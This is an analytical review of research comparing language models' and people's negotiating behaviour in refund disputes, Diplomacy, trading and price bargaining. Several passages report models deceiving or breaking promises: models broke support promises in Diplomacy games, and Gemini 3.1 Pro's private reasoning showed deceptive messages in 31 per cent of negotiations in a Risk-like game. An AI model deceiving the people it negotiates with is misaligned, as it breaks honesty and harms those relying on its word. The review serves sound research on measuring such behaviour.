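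Lower offers could have the opposite effect. In Osaka, GPT-5.4 refused nearly a fifth of people's unequal opening offers, even though its counteroffer was almost always worth less to it than the offer it had refused. It typically asked to keep about 42 points, which the delay reduced to about 17. This could be reciprocity, or GPT-5.4 may have ignored the loss from the delay. Either way, people who offer an AI less will probably get more refusals from it.

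In the jersey dispute, refusals like these could count as escalation. If a buyer proposes something one-sided, such as "Give me a full refund and I'll think about my review", and the seller answers by citing the refund policy, the seller's escalation ratio rises. A model could therefore seem more aggressive towards people than towards a copy of itself only because people's offers are worse.

People might also be ruder to a machine, and some models may be rude in return. The AlphaGalileo press release *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a study that placed ChatGPT 4.0 in five real quarrels over parking spaces, where it could escalate when the people did. The Osaka participants had no way to be rude, so their milder feelings towards the AI don't establish how people would write to one that refused them a refund.

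KODIS could provide some evidence, because it records whether people thought their partner was human. But a person may have guessed that GPT-4 was an AI because it stayed oddly polite, so the belief could be a result of the model's behaviour as well as a cause of it. A cleaner experiment would use one model and one prompt, and tell a random half of the participants that they were facing an AI and the rest that they were facing a person. Any difference in the model's escalation ratio would then have to come from what people wrote to it.

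## Negotiation tactics of models and people in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, has seven players and can last for weeks, whereas the jersey dispute involves two parties and one grievance and ends within a few messages. Each player runs a great power and tries to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. Before each move the players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then all submit secret orders at once. A unit can support another player's attack, and the powers start roughly equal, so players need each other's help. But promises aren't binding and only one player can win outright, so players may later attack their allies.

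Friendly words are weaker evidence of cooperation in Diplomacy than in a dispute over a refund. If England promises to support a German fleet into Sweden, it gives up nothing until it submits its orders, and Germany may agree to the plan and then attack Norway. Threats also carry a different risk. A buyer in KODIS faces one opponent, once, while a Diplomacy player who threatens a neighbour may need that neighbour next season, and the neighbour can look for other allies in the meantime.

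### Eight tactics and no threats

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared messages by three language models with messages by people. Most of the human messages came from 4,000 games on the website WebDiplomacy. The site's administrator picked games in which more than three players met a standard for experience, reliability and past wins. The researchers used a smaller collection of about 11,000 messages from ten games to check the labels.

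The labels cover eight tactics, grouped by Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: ethos (credibility), logos (argument) and pathos (emotion). The examples here are invented.

| Mode | Tactic | What the sender does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Game move | Discusses plans or goals for a move | "I'll support you into Burgundy." |
| Ethos | Share information | Passes on news about a third player | "Austria told me Italy is heading west." |
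| Logos | Reasoning | Justifies a move or speculates about one | "If you take Marseilles, France can't hold Spain." |
| Pathos | Rapport | Builds trust between the two players | "Let's keep this between us." |
| Pathos | Apologies | Expresses regret | "Sorry about Norway." |
| Pathos | Personal thoughts | Reveals opinions or feelings | "I'm in a bit of a spot, honestly." |
| Pathos | Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | "That was a clever retreat." |
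| Pathos | Reassurance | Restores the recipient's confidence | "You're safe in the south, I promise." |

A message can have several labels. Some labels overlap by design, since the instructions for human annotators define compliments, reassurance and apologies as ways of building rapport. A greeting also counts as a compliment.

None of the eight is a threat, an accusation or a refusal. "Leave Munich or I'll take Berlin" counts as a game move, just like an offer of support, although under the IRP coding the threat would be a use of power and the offer a proposal. The study can't show whether models escalate more than people do.

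The gap comes from an earlier taxonomy that Li and colleagues adapted. Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, designed it for exchanges that benefit both sides. They annotated only sentences of at least five words that the senders had marked as truthful. Hostile language may have fallen under other labels. In their data, words like "hate" and "kill" helped to predict the reasoning label, though players may have been talking about eliminating France from the game.

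### Checking the judging model

People find these tactics hard to label. Jaidka and colleagues first paid online workers to do it, but only one of their four labels, reasoning, was reliable enough to use. Five annotators with degrees in linguistics then relabelled 6,000 sentences. Li and colleagues used a language model to label messages instead. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand, and the team tested three small models against those labels with four prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did best when its prompt included both definitions and examples. The wording of the prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

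They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The three human annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.678, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with them was moderate on average, high for apologies and compliments, and lower for personal thoughts. For a yes-or-no label, the agreement expected by chance is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers.

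The high scores are less impressive than they look, because apologies and compliments are rare. Suppose people find an apology in 5 messages out of 100 and the model finds none. They agree on 95 messages, π is 2.5 per cent, chance agreement is about 5 per cent, and AC1 is 0.95. Kappa, a more familiar measure, would be about zero. Li and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be low even for good annotators when a label is rare. That is true, but AC1 can then be high even for an annotator that never detects the label.

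As with the KODIS labels, people wrote all the messages used to check the judge, so it may be less accurate on messages written by models. In one of the paper's examples, the R1-trained Llama model described below writes that it appreciates "our growing naval presence" and is confident that the allies will achieve their goals. The message has the apology label, although it doesn't apologise for anything.

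### Tactics and success

Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B label the WebDiplomacy games and compared each player's tactics with the supply centres they gained that year. The second column below is the simple correlation. The third comes from a regression that includes all eight tactics and message length.

| Tactic | Correlation with gains | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
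| Rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Share information | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Every tactic correlates with success on its own, but people who write more use more of everything. With length and the other tactics held constant, only game moves and rapport still go with gains. Li and colleagues conclude that ethos and logos work best and that players are sceptical of pathos. Their coefficients don't fit this well. Reasoning is the only logos tactic and its coefficient is negative, while rapport belongs to pathos and has the second-highest. (The text also gives rapport's coefficient as 0.51, against 0.405 in the table.)

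A statistical model given a player's tactics correctly predicted whether they would gain centres about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a simple baseline. Eventual winners used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres. At five centres, for example, winners averaged 20 a year and losers 12.5. The difference was significant between four and eight centres, but not at three or above eight.

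This doesn't show that talking well wins games. A player about to capture something has more moves to discuss, and strong players may be more diligent at both talking and planning. Experiments with Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy system, which combines a language model with a separate planner, also suggest caution. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games in which copies of Cicero played one another using different kinds of messages. The most useful kind gained players only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8.

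Cicero won 20 of 24 games that included people, although it was less persuasive than they were. People followed 10.9 per cent of its suggestions and 21.1 per cent of each other's. Human players don't have Cicero's planner, so conversation may matter more to them, but a correlation between tactics and gains can't show how much.

### Style profiles and distances

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 negotiation phases, each containing all the messages two players exchanged before submitting their orders. A model took the place of one player and replied to the other player's last message. The researchers prompted it with the conversation so far, the previous orders and the board position, and instructed it to get the other player to make moves that would help its own side.

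The judge gave each speaker a 1 or a 0 for each tactic in each phase. Li and colleagues divided these marks by the number of sentences and averaged them over the phases, which gives every speaker a profile of eight numbers. With m for a model's numbers and h for people's, they measured the gap in two ways:

L2 distance = √Σ(m − h)²

cosine distance = 1 − Σmh ÷ (√Σm² × √Σh²)

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the profiles. Cosine distance compares the mix of tactics, regardless of how often the speaker uses them overall. In this invented example, the values for the other five tactics are all zero.

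| | Game move | Reasoning | Rapport | L2 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Model A uses the tactics in the same proportions as people but at half the rate, so it is closest to them by cosine distance and furthest by L2 distance. Its low rate may mean only that it writes longer messages. The judge records only whether a message contains a tactic, and the formula divides that by the number of sentences, so the L2 distance depends partly on message length. For example, a one-sentence message that proposes a move scores 1 for game moves, while a four-sentence message that proposes a move in every sentence scores a quarter.

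### Which models came closest

The three models, all small and from 2024 or 2025, were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, another Llama model of the same size trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral's Magistral 24B. Magistral came closest to people. The R1-trained Llama was furthest from them, with its largest gaps in game moves and information about other players. All three did poorly on personal thoughts and reassurance.

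Li and colleagues give the distances only in charts. The distances have no sign, so they don't show whether a model used a tactic too much or too little. A separate count of word types does show a direction. Each cell for a model gives its rate before and after the training described below.

| Type of word | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Magistral 24B | R1-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (pathos) | 0.184 | 0.138 → 0.138 | 0.154 → 0.156 | 0.205 → 0.206 |
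| Reasoning (logos) | 0.253 | 0.284 → 0.270 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.179 → 0.185 |
| Credibility and relationships (ethos) | 0.317 | 0.455 → 0.438 | 0.505 → 0.513 | 0.630 → 0.642 |

All three models used far more ethos words than people, and the R1-trained Llama used about twice as many. This category differs from the ethos tactic because it includes social and polite language, such as apologies and compliments. The L2 distance between each model's three rates and people's is about 0.15 for Llama, 0.20 for Magistral and 0.32 for the R1-trained Llama. Llama is the most human-like by this measure, so the ranking depends on the measure used, as it did in the jersey dispute.

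Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on maths and coding may have made the R1-trained Llama worse at imitating people. The gap between it and the ordinary Llama is consistent with this. But Magistral, which is also a reasoning model, came closest to people's tactics. It is three times the size, which may have helped.

The prompt could explain part of the gap in sharing information. Human players had been talking to several others and could report what they had heard. The models were given only the board and one conversation, so they had less to pass on. All three models had this limitation, so it doesn't explain why the R1-trained Llama did worst.

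### Training on human messages

Li and colleagues next trained the three models on 18,420 turns of human dialogue from phases in which a player's number of supply centres increased. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models learned to predict what the person wrote next and were not rewarded for getting good deals.

All three moved closer to the human profile. The R1-trained Llama improved most, by 2.2 per cent in cosine distance, and Magistral improved by 0.7 per cent. If these are percentage points, the larger improvement is about equal to the cosine distance between people and Model B in the invented example. Rapport, compliments and apologies came closest to human levels, but the gaps in personal thoughts and reassurance remained.

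The word counts are less encouraging. Llama's use of reasoning and ethos words moved closer to people's, but the other two models' use of ethos words moved further away, as did Magistral's use of reasoning words. All the changes were tiny compared with the remaining gaps. The table's caption includes an unexplained note, "values swapped between Base and LoRA". If that means the columns are in the wrong order, each change went in the opposite direction.

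Li and colleagues didn't have the models play any games, so it is unknown whether the training made them better at Diplomacy. One printed message suggests that a model can produce tactics that resemble people's without being skilled at the game. The message, generated by the R1-trained Llama, includes a promise to send an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. The paper describes this as an explicit plan, and it would count as a game move, the tactic most closely linked to success. But neither order is possible. The fleet would need several turns, and an army can cross the map in one turn only if fleets carry it between coasts, but Moscow is inland.

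The human baseline further complicates the comparison because many of the WebDiplomacy players were regulars, who know the game's jargon and how much detail an ally expects. A first-time player might also be far from these players' profile. Kwon and colleagues measured how much human disputes differed from one another, but Li and colleagues report no such figure for their players, so it is hard to judge whether Magistral's distance from them is large. Comparing novices with regulars would help to distinguish general features of human writing from those that come from knowing Diplomacy.

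### What whole games add

A single reply also can't show whether a model keeps its promises or becomes more hostile as a game goes on. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had general-purpose models play whole games as France. As measured by an emotion classifier, Alibaba's Qwen3 became more aggressive over time, while Mistral Small and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed mild. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, started out aggressive against weak opponents but was much more restrained against strong ones. A description of a model's style based on games against one kind of opponent could therefore be misleading.

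Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the models' promises with their next orders. By this measure, Gemini broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi broke 51 per cent. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's units, but kept most promises to stay neutral. Some promises were probably broken through incompetence, since the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the tested models' orders as invalid, and support orders are especially easy to get wrong. The study had no human players for comparison.

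In Wongkamjan and colleagues' data from games that people played with Cicero, people suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them and 7.1 per cent of each other's. Yet Cicero seems to have broken commitments to people about half as often as they broke them to each other, in 0.8 per cent of messages against 1.5 per cent. These two rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real. People, who knew that a bot was playing, admitted to lying in 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of those to other people.

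Newer models have faced people in a simpler game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a four-player war game based on Risk, with private talks and non-binding promises. Forty people played 82 games, each against three models. Models then played from the same starting positions, with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or a mixture of six models in the person's place.

| | People | Six models, averaged | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
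|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

In their introduction, O'Neill and colleagues give people's deal rate as 73.5 per cent. Models agreed more readily than people and promised far more help, just as they made more cooperative moves in the jersey dispute. O'Neill and colleagues call people significantly less reliable partners, but people differed significantly only from Gemini in how often they kept agreements. People knew they were playing against AI, so they may have treated these opponents worse than they would have treated other people.

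Gemini accepted most offers unchanged and still won about as often as people did, so agreeing easily didn't stop it from competing. Its private reasoning indicated that it had sent a deceptive message in 31 per cent of its negotiations. Someone labelling only the messages, with labels like rapport and reassurance, would count the deceptive ones the same way as sincere ones.

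## Concessions in trading and price bargaining

The IRP coding labels a proposal cooperative whether the negotiator gives up a cent or a thousand dollars. The models in the jersey dispute began conceding earlier than people, but the labels don't show how much they gave up. To measure that, researchers need tasks where every offer has a known value to each side, such as trading games and price negotiations.

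### Three traders and their chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Every other colour has a different value for each player, anywhere from 10 cents to a dollar, and players know only their own values. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two accept or refuse at the same time, and if both accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade. Each player makes three offers, so a game has nine turns. Players can't send messages.

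The 216 human players, all in the United States, played 144 games with chips in two, three or four colours. Each earned $4 plus their surplus (the amount by which trading raised the value of their chips) from one of their two games. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of three copies of GPT-4o, three copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro (both models from 2024) and three "Bayesian agents". The Bayesian agents are programs written for this game that estimate how much other players value their chips from the offers those players accept and refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind.

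In one game from the paper, Player 3 values blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents. Player 1 offers nine blue for nine red, and Player 3 accepts, gaining $1.80 (9 × 0.30 − 9 × 0.10). On the next turn, Player 2 offers ten blue for ten red. This trade would have gained Player 3 $2.00, but Player 3 has only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this "forced regret", because an earlier trade ruled out a better one.

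They compared each group's total surplus with the most it could have earned if someone who knew every value had redistributed the chips without making anyone worse off. The table's last four rows are for the three-colour game.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible surplus, two colours | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| Share of possible surplus, three colours | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
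| Share of possible surplus, four colours | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |
| Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |
| Proposer's average gain if accepted, refused offers | $1.83 | $0.35 | $0.53 | $3.39 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, accepted offers | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, refused offers | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o and people earned about the same in total, with no significant differences between them. But GPT-4o's successful offers gave away nearly two chips for each one requested and earned the proposer about a third as much as people's did. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted such offers. People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips and refused one another's offers more often, especially those that asked for more than they gave. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were also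 refused often, but they earned the most in total.

Many people said afterwards that they had tried to be fair or to help everyone gain, but twice as many mentioned maximising profit. One-for-one offers may also be a rule of thumb, since equal numbers of chips rarely have equal value.

Such different offers can produce similar totals because the number of green chips a player asks for doesn't change a trade's total surplus. Suppose Ana values blue chips at 20 cents, Ben values them at 90, and both value green chips at 50. If Ana gives Ben five blue chips for four green ones, she gains $1.00 and he gains $2.50. If she asks for eight green chips instead, she gains $3.00 and he gains 50 cents. The total is $3.50 either way. In a group where everyone makes generous offers, players get back as responders what they give away as proposers. GPT-4o would probably do worse against Bayesian agents,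 but the study didn't test mixed groups.

GPT-4o's apparent generosity may have been unintentional. Its prompt instructed it to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose money, but some of its offers did. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted offers cost it an average of 31 cents each. People's screens showed what their chips would be worth if the offer succeeded. The models had to calculate this themselves when proposing, although the prompt gave them the figure when they were responding. That alone could lead a model to make poor offers and readily accept other players' poor offers.

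Qian and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 90 per cent of these models' offers were one chip for one chip. The models look as fair as people when judged by the ratio of chips, but they earned much less because they traded so few chips at a time.

### When negotiators concede

In price bargaining, negotiators also have to decide when to concede. *LLM Rationalis?* covers negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller can't accept less than $225,000 and the buyer can't pay more than $235,000, so a price of $230,000 splits the possible gain equally. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself, and the human data came from an earlier study of the same task.

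The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so a buyer's offers rise from near d − b towards d + b. A larger a makes the rise more sudden, and c determines when it happens. Two measures come from this curve. Burstiness is a × b, after rescaling both numbers to lie between 0 and 1 across all the negotiations. Without the rescaling, a × b is the fastest rate of concession per turn. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

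index = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a| × T),

where T is the number of turns and 1.32 ÷ |a| is roughly how many turns the steep part of the curve lasts. A score near 1 means that the concessions came in a short burst, and a score near 0 means that they were spread over the whole negotiation.

Here are two invented buyers, with offers in thousands of dollars. The sudden buyer has a = 1, b = 5 and c = 3. The gradual buyer has a = 0.25, b = 8 and c = 0.75. Both have d = 225.

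| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | a × b | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden buyer | 220.2 | 221.2 | 225.0 | 228.8 | 229.8 | 230.0 | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Gradual buyer | 221.3 | 223.0 | 225.0 | 227.0 | 228.7 | 230.1 | 2.0 | 0.12 |

Both buyers end up at about $230,000 after raising their offers by $9,000 or $10,000, but one scores as rigid and the other as flexible. The index therefore measures when someone concedes, not how much. It also works badly for a buyer who never changes their offer, because the curve can fit a flat line with b at zero and any value of a. If the fit happens to have a tiny a, this buyer scores as very flexible.

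The table shows the medians when the two sides could write messages. Results were similar when they could exchange only numbers.

| | Final price | Burstiness, buyer / seller | Rigidity index, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 / 0.47 | 0.008 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.74 |
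| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.56 |

The models timed their concessions much like people when selling, but conceded more gradually than people when buying. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and so got the entire $10,000 of possible gain. This is evidence against the researchers' interpretation of its index of 0.008 as a sign of an over-compliant buyer. By the same index, GPT-4o-mini's sellers were slightly more rigid than human sellers, yet they got none of the possible gain.

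The models gave too much away mainly when selling. Several revealed their minimum price early, although their instructions forbade it, and this probably explains much of the result. Human sellers did better because people typically settled exactly halfway, so human buyers also paid more than model buyers did.

*LLM Rationalis?* also tests whether models adjust to bargaining power. The prompts gave one or both sides a strong or weak position by changing their alternatives and how urgently they needed a deal. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby:

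| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini got a worse price when it was desperate for a deal, as expected, and only as the buyer. With o4-mini, a seller desperate to sell got $8,700 more than one in no hurry. GPT-4o-mini settled at the same price every time, as did GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini when they weren't given the details about the house.

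The prompts may be partly responsible. The strong buyer's prompt mentions other houses at similar prices, and the weak buyer's mentions new children and a wife who wants to move soon. But both give the buyer a target of $225,000 and a limit of $235,000, and the seller's minimum doesn't change. A model that bargains only from these numbers will settle at the same price in every scenario. The study has no human data for these scenarios, so we don't know how much the stories would have affected people's bargaining.

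Some models' offers don't fit an S-shaped curve. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes buyers, especially GPT-4o-mini, that lowered their own earlier offers. People rarely do this, and it looks more like a failure to track the negotiation than a tough bargaining strategy.

### Concessions without a return

When only the price is negotiable, every dollar one side gives up goes to the other. When a deal has several parts, a negotiator can give up something unimportant in exchange for something that matters more. Cosentino and colleagues used such a deal to distinguish generosity from strategy. Their buyer and seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model, warranty and trade-in value. Each side had private priorities, drawn at random. A score of 0 meant a side did no better than it would have without a deal, and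 1 meant it got the best contract possible.

Both sides were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
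| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 produced almost the same gain for the buyer (0.070) and a smaller loss for the seller (0.016). Both losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the sellers.

The buyer's gain with Qwen may come from leaving out failed negotiations. These averages probably cover only completed deals, as the paper's later ones do, and more negotiations failed when only the seller had the information. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing the seller lowers the buyer's average slightly, from about 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer still gains when failures are counted this way.

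The models seemed to understand what the other side wanted. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract the negotiators' beliefs about this from their written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the informed buyers' beliefs were correct. Much of this was reading comprehension, since the informed buyers had the answers in their prompt, but uninformed agents also did better than chance.

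To see what the agents did with this knowledge, the researchers scored each revised offer in two ways:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ

In both formulas, Δ is the change in one term of the offer. The first sum covers the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side, and d is +1 if the agent believed the other side wanted more of that term and −1 if it believed they wanted less. The second sum covers the K terms that mattered most to the agent itself, and the sign of its weight θ shows which direction it preferred.

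Suppose a seller cares most about price and believes the buyer wants the car soon. The seller brings delivery forward from 30 days to 20, a concession of 0.19 of the seller's permitted range, and raises the price by $3,000, which is 0.10 of the range. With K = 1, the seller's own gain is 0.10, so this is a trade. If the seller brings delivery forward and leaves the price alone, the concession is still 0.19 but the own gain is zero.

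In the experiment, when one side made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually close to zero or negative. Sellers accommodated buyers more than buyers accommodated sellers. When only one side had the extra information, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions.

This measure misses delayed repayment. A seller who offers faster delivery might get a better price two turns later, as happens when people exchange favours. But the final contracts suggest that sellers mostly weren't repaid. When the two sides wanted different options for terms like the model, interior or warranty, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got a price within about $1,000 of what sellers got when the buyer gave way. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone mentioned and only weakly on how much either side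 cared about price.

The prompt encouraged the agents to agree by describing a deal as important and advising them to accept anything better than no deal. However, it also told them not to give up things they wanted without getting something back, and informed agents had instructions to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed most. The unreciprocated concessions therefore look more like a failure to carry out a strategy than a decision to be kind. There was no human comparison, and people may also make many such concessions.

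The rule mentioned earlier, which made both agents state a trade before every offer, didn't solve the problem. A contract is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. With informed agents, the average distance from the nearest efficient contract was 0.053 without the rule and 0.058 with it. Failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance.

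One exchange helps explain why. The buyer offered a down payment of 15 per cent in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller answered by offering accessories in return for lowering the allowance back to $5,000. Each offer is a sensible trade by itself, and both count as cooperative proposals under the IRP coding, but together they mostly cancel each other out.

### Agreement rates in a supply chain

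The models discussed so far were small, old or both. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In its negotiations, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate an order size and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They have ten rounds to agree, and both earn nothing if they fail.

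Suppose demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 40, which cost the seller $1,200 to produce. Some will probably go unsold, so the buyer can expect about $2,160 in sales rather than the $2,400 that all 40 would bring in. Any payment between $1,200 and $2,160 gives both sides a profit. A buyer who forgets about unsold units might pay $2,300 and lose $140.

The study covers 9,840 negotiations, but its main results come from 2,160 in which each model faced a copy of itself. These ended in agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and produced 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the agreement rate was 96.4 per cent.

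Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a game-theory solution in which both sides act rationally at every point given what they believe about each other. Rational negotiators in this game always agree, because every possible order leaves room for a profitable contract and neither side has an alternative. The models' 98.9 per cent agreement rate is therefore slightly below the rational rate, so it isn't by itself evidence that they were too accommodating.

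The models also took longer than rational negotiators, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. The prompt gave each side a discount factor, which made its profit worth less with every extra round. After discounting, the models kept 66 per cent of the possible joint profit, compared with 96 per cent for rational negotiators. By this standard, the models held out for too long. In practice, an extra round between two programs takes seconds, so the delay would usually matter less than it did in this test.

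The clearest evidence of bad bargaining is the contracts that lost money for one side. They would count as successes in a tally of agreements, but the prompts told both agents not to accept them. The oldest model from each company accepted them anyway in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max never did. GPT-4o mini accepted them most often, in 36.2 per cent of negotiations, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 20 per cent. These two were the only models in the study that don't reason before answering. In about four-fifths of the loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from sales.

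In deals that were profitable for both sides, the models split the profit more evenly than rational bargainers would have. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, a rational buyer would have got about 13 per cent of the profit, but the models' buyers got 40 per cent. When delay hurt the seller more, a rational buyer would have got about 91 per cent, but the models' buyers got 71 per cent. In both cases the stronger side gave up part of its advantage, which could reflect a preference for fairness or a failure to work out how strong its position was.

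Qwen3-Max was a large exception to even splits. When both sides were Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91 per cent of the profit, apparently largely because the model resists so little as a seller. As a buyer facing GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it got only about 60 per cent, and as a seller it kept 27 per cent. Negotiations between copies alone couldn't have shown whether the uneven split came from an aggressive buyer or a weak seller.

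### Cooperation or poor bargaining?

A model that agrees often may be cooperative, bad at bargaining, or right to take the deals on offer. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to tell these apart. Thirteen models bargain over a price with a simulated opponent that follows fixed rules and has a secret limit. Because every model faces the same opponent, differences in the results come from the models. In some negotiations, no price is acceptable to both sides, so the right decision is to leave.

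Where a deal is possible, they split a model's result into two parts:

overall share of the gain = agreement rate × average share per agreement

A model that always agrees and gets 30 per cent of the gain each time has the same overall share, 30 per cent, as one that agrees 60 per cent of the time and gets half the gain when it does. The first should probably hold out for more, while the second should probably compromise more often. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how much they got from them.

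Agreeing to a deal when no acceptable one exists is harder to excuse, because a model instructed to protect its own side has then failed to do so. *PieArena* used a scenario of this kind to screen models before ranking them, and excluded any that didn't reliably walk away. Its results therefore describe only models that had passed this test.

When a deal covers several issues, its total value also helps distinguish generosity from missed trades. An employer who offers a higher salary out of kindness moves money to the candidate without reducing the total. If the total is low, the two sides have missed trades that could have helped both. In *PieArena*'s job negotiation, 23 pairs of business students achieved 87 per cent of the possible joint gain on average. Pairs of GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 and pairs of GPT-4.1 achieved only about 80 per cent, a shortfall that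 generosity can't explain.

Strong models don't generally give away their share of the gain from a trade. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 kept 44 to 50 per cent of the gain as a buyer across different price levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 42 to 48 per cent. Weaker models' shares varied more with the price.

Much of the weaker models' apparent cooperation is probably poor bargaining. They accepted losses, revealed their minimum price or gave things up for nothing, all against their instructions. The newest models' high agreement rates are mostly what a competent negotiator would achieve. None of these experiments shows that a model was deliberately generous, which would require evidence that it understood what it was giving up, could have got a better deal and still chose to concede.

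The chip game would be a good way to test whether GPT-4o's concessions come from arithmetic errors. Qian and colleagues could show the model its gain from each offer before it proposes a trade, as they did for people, and then have it choose between a generous trade and a more profitable one that the other players would also accept. If it still chose the generous trade, arithmetic errors would no longer be a good explanation for its concessions. If it switched to the more profitable trade, its earlier concessions were probably mistakes.

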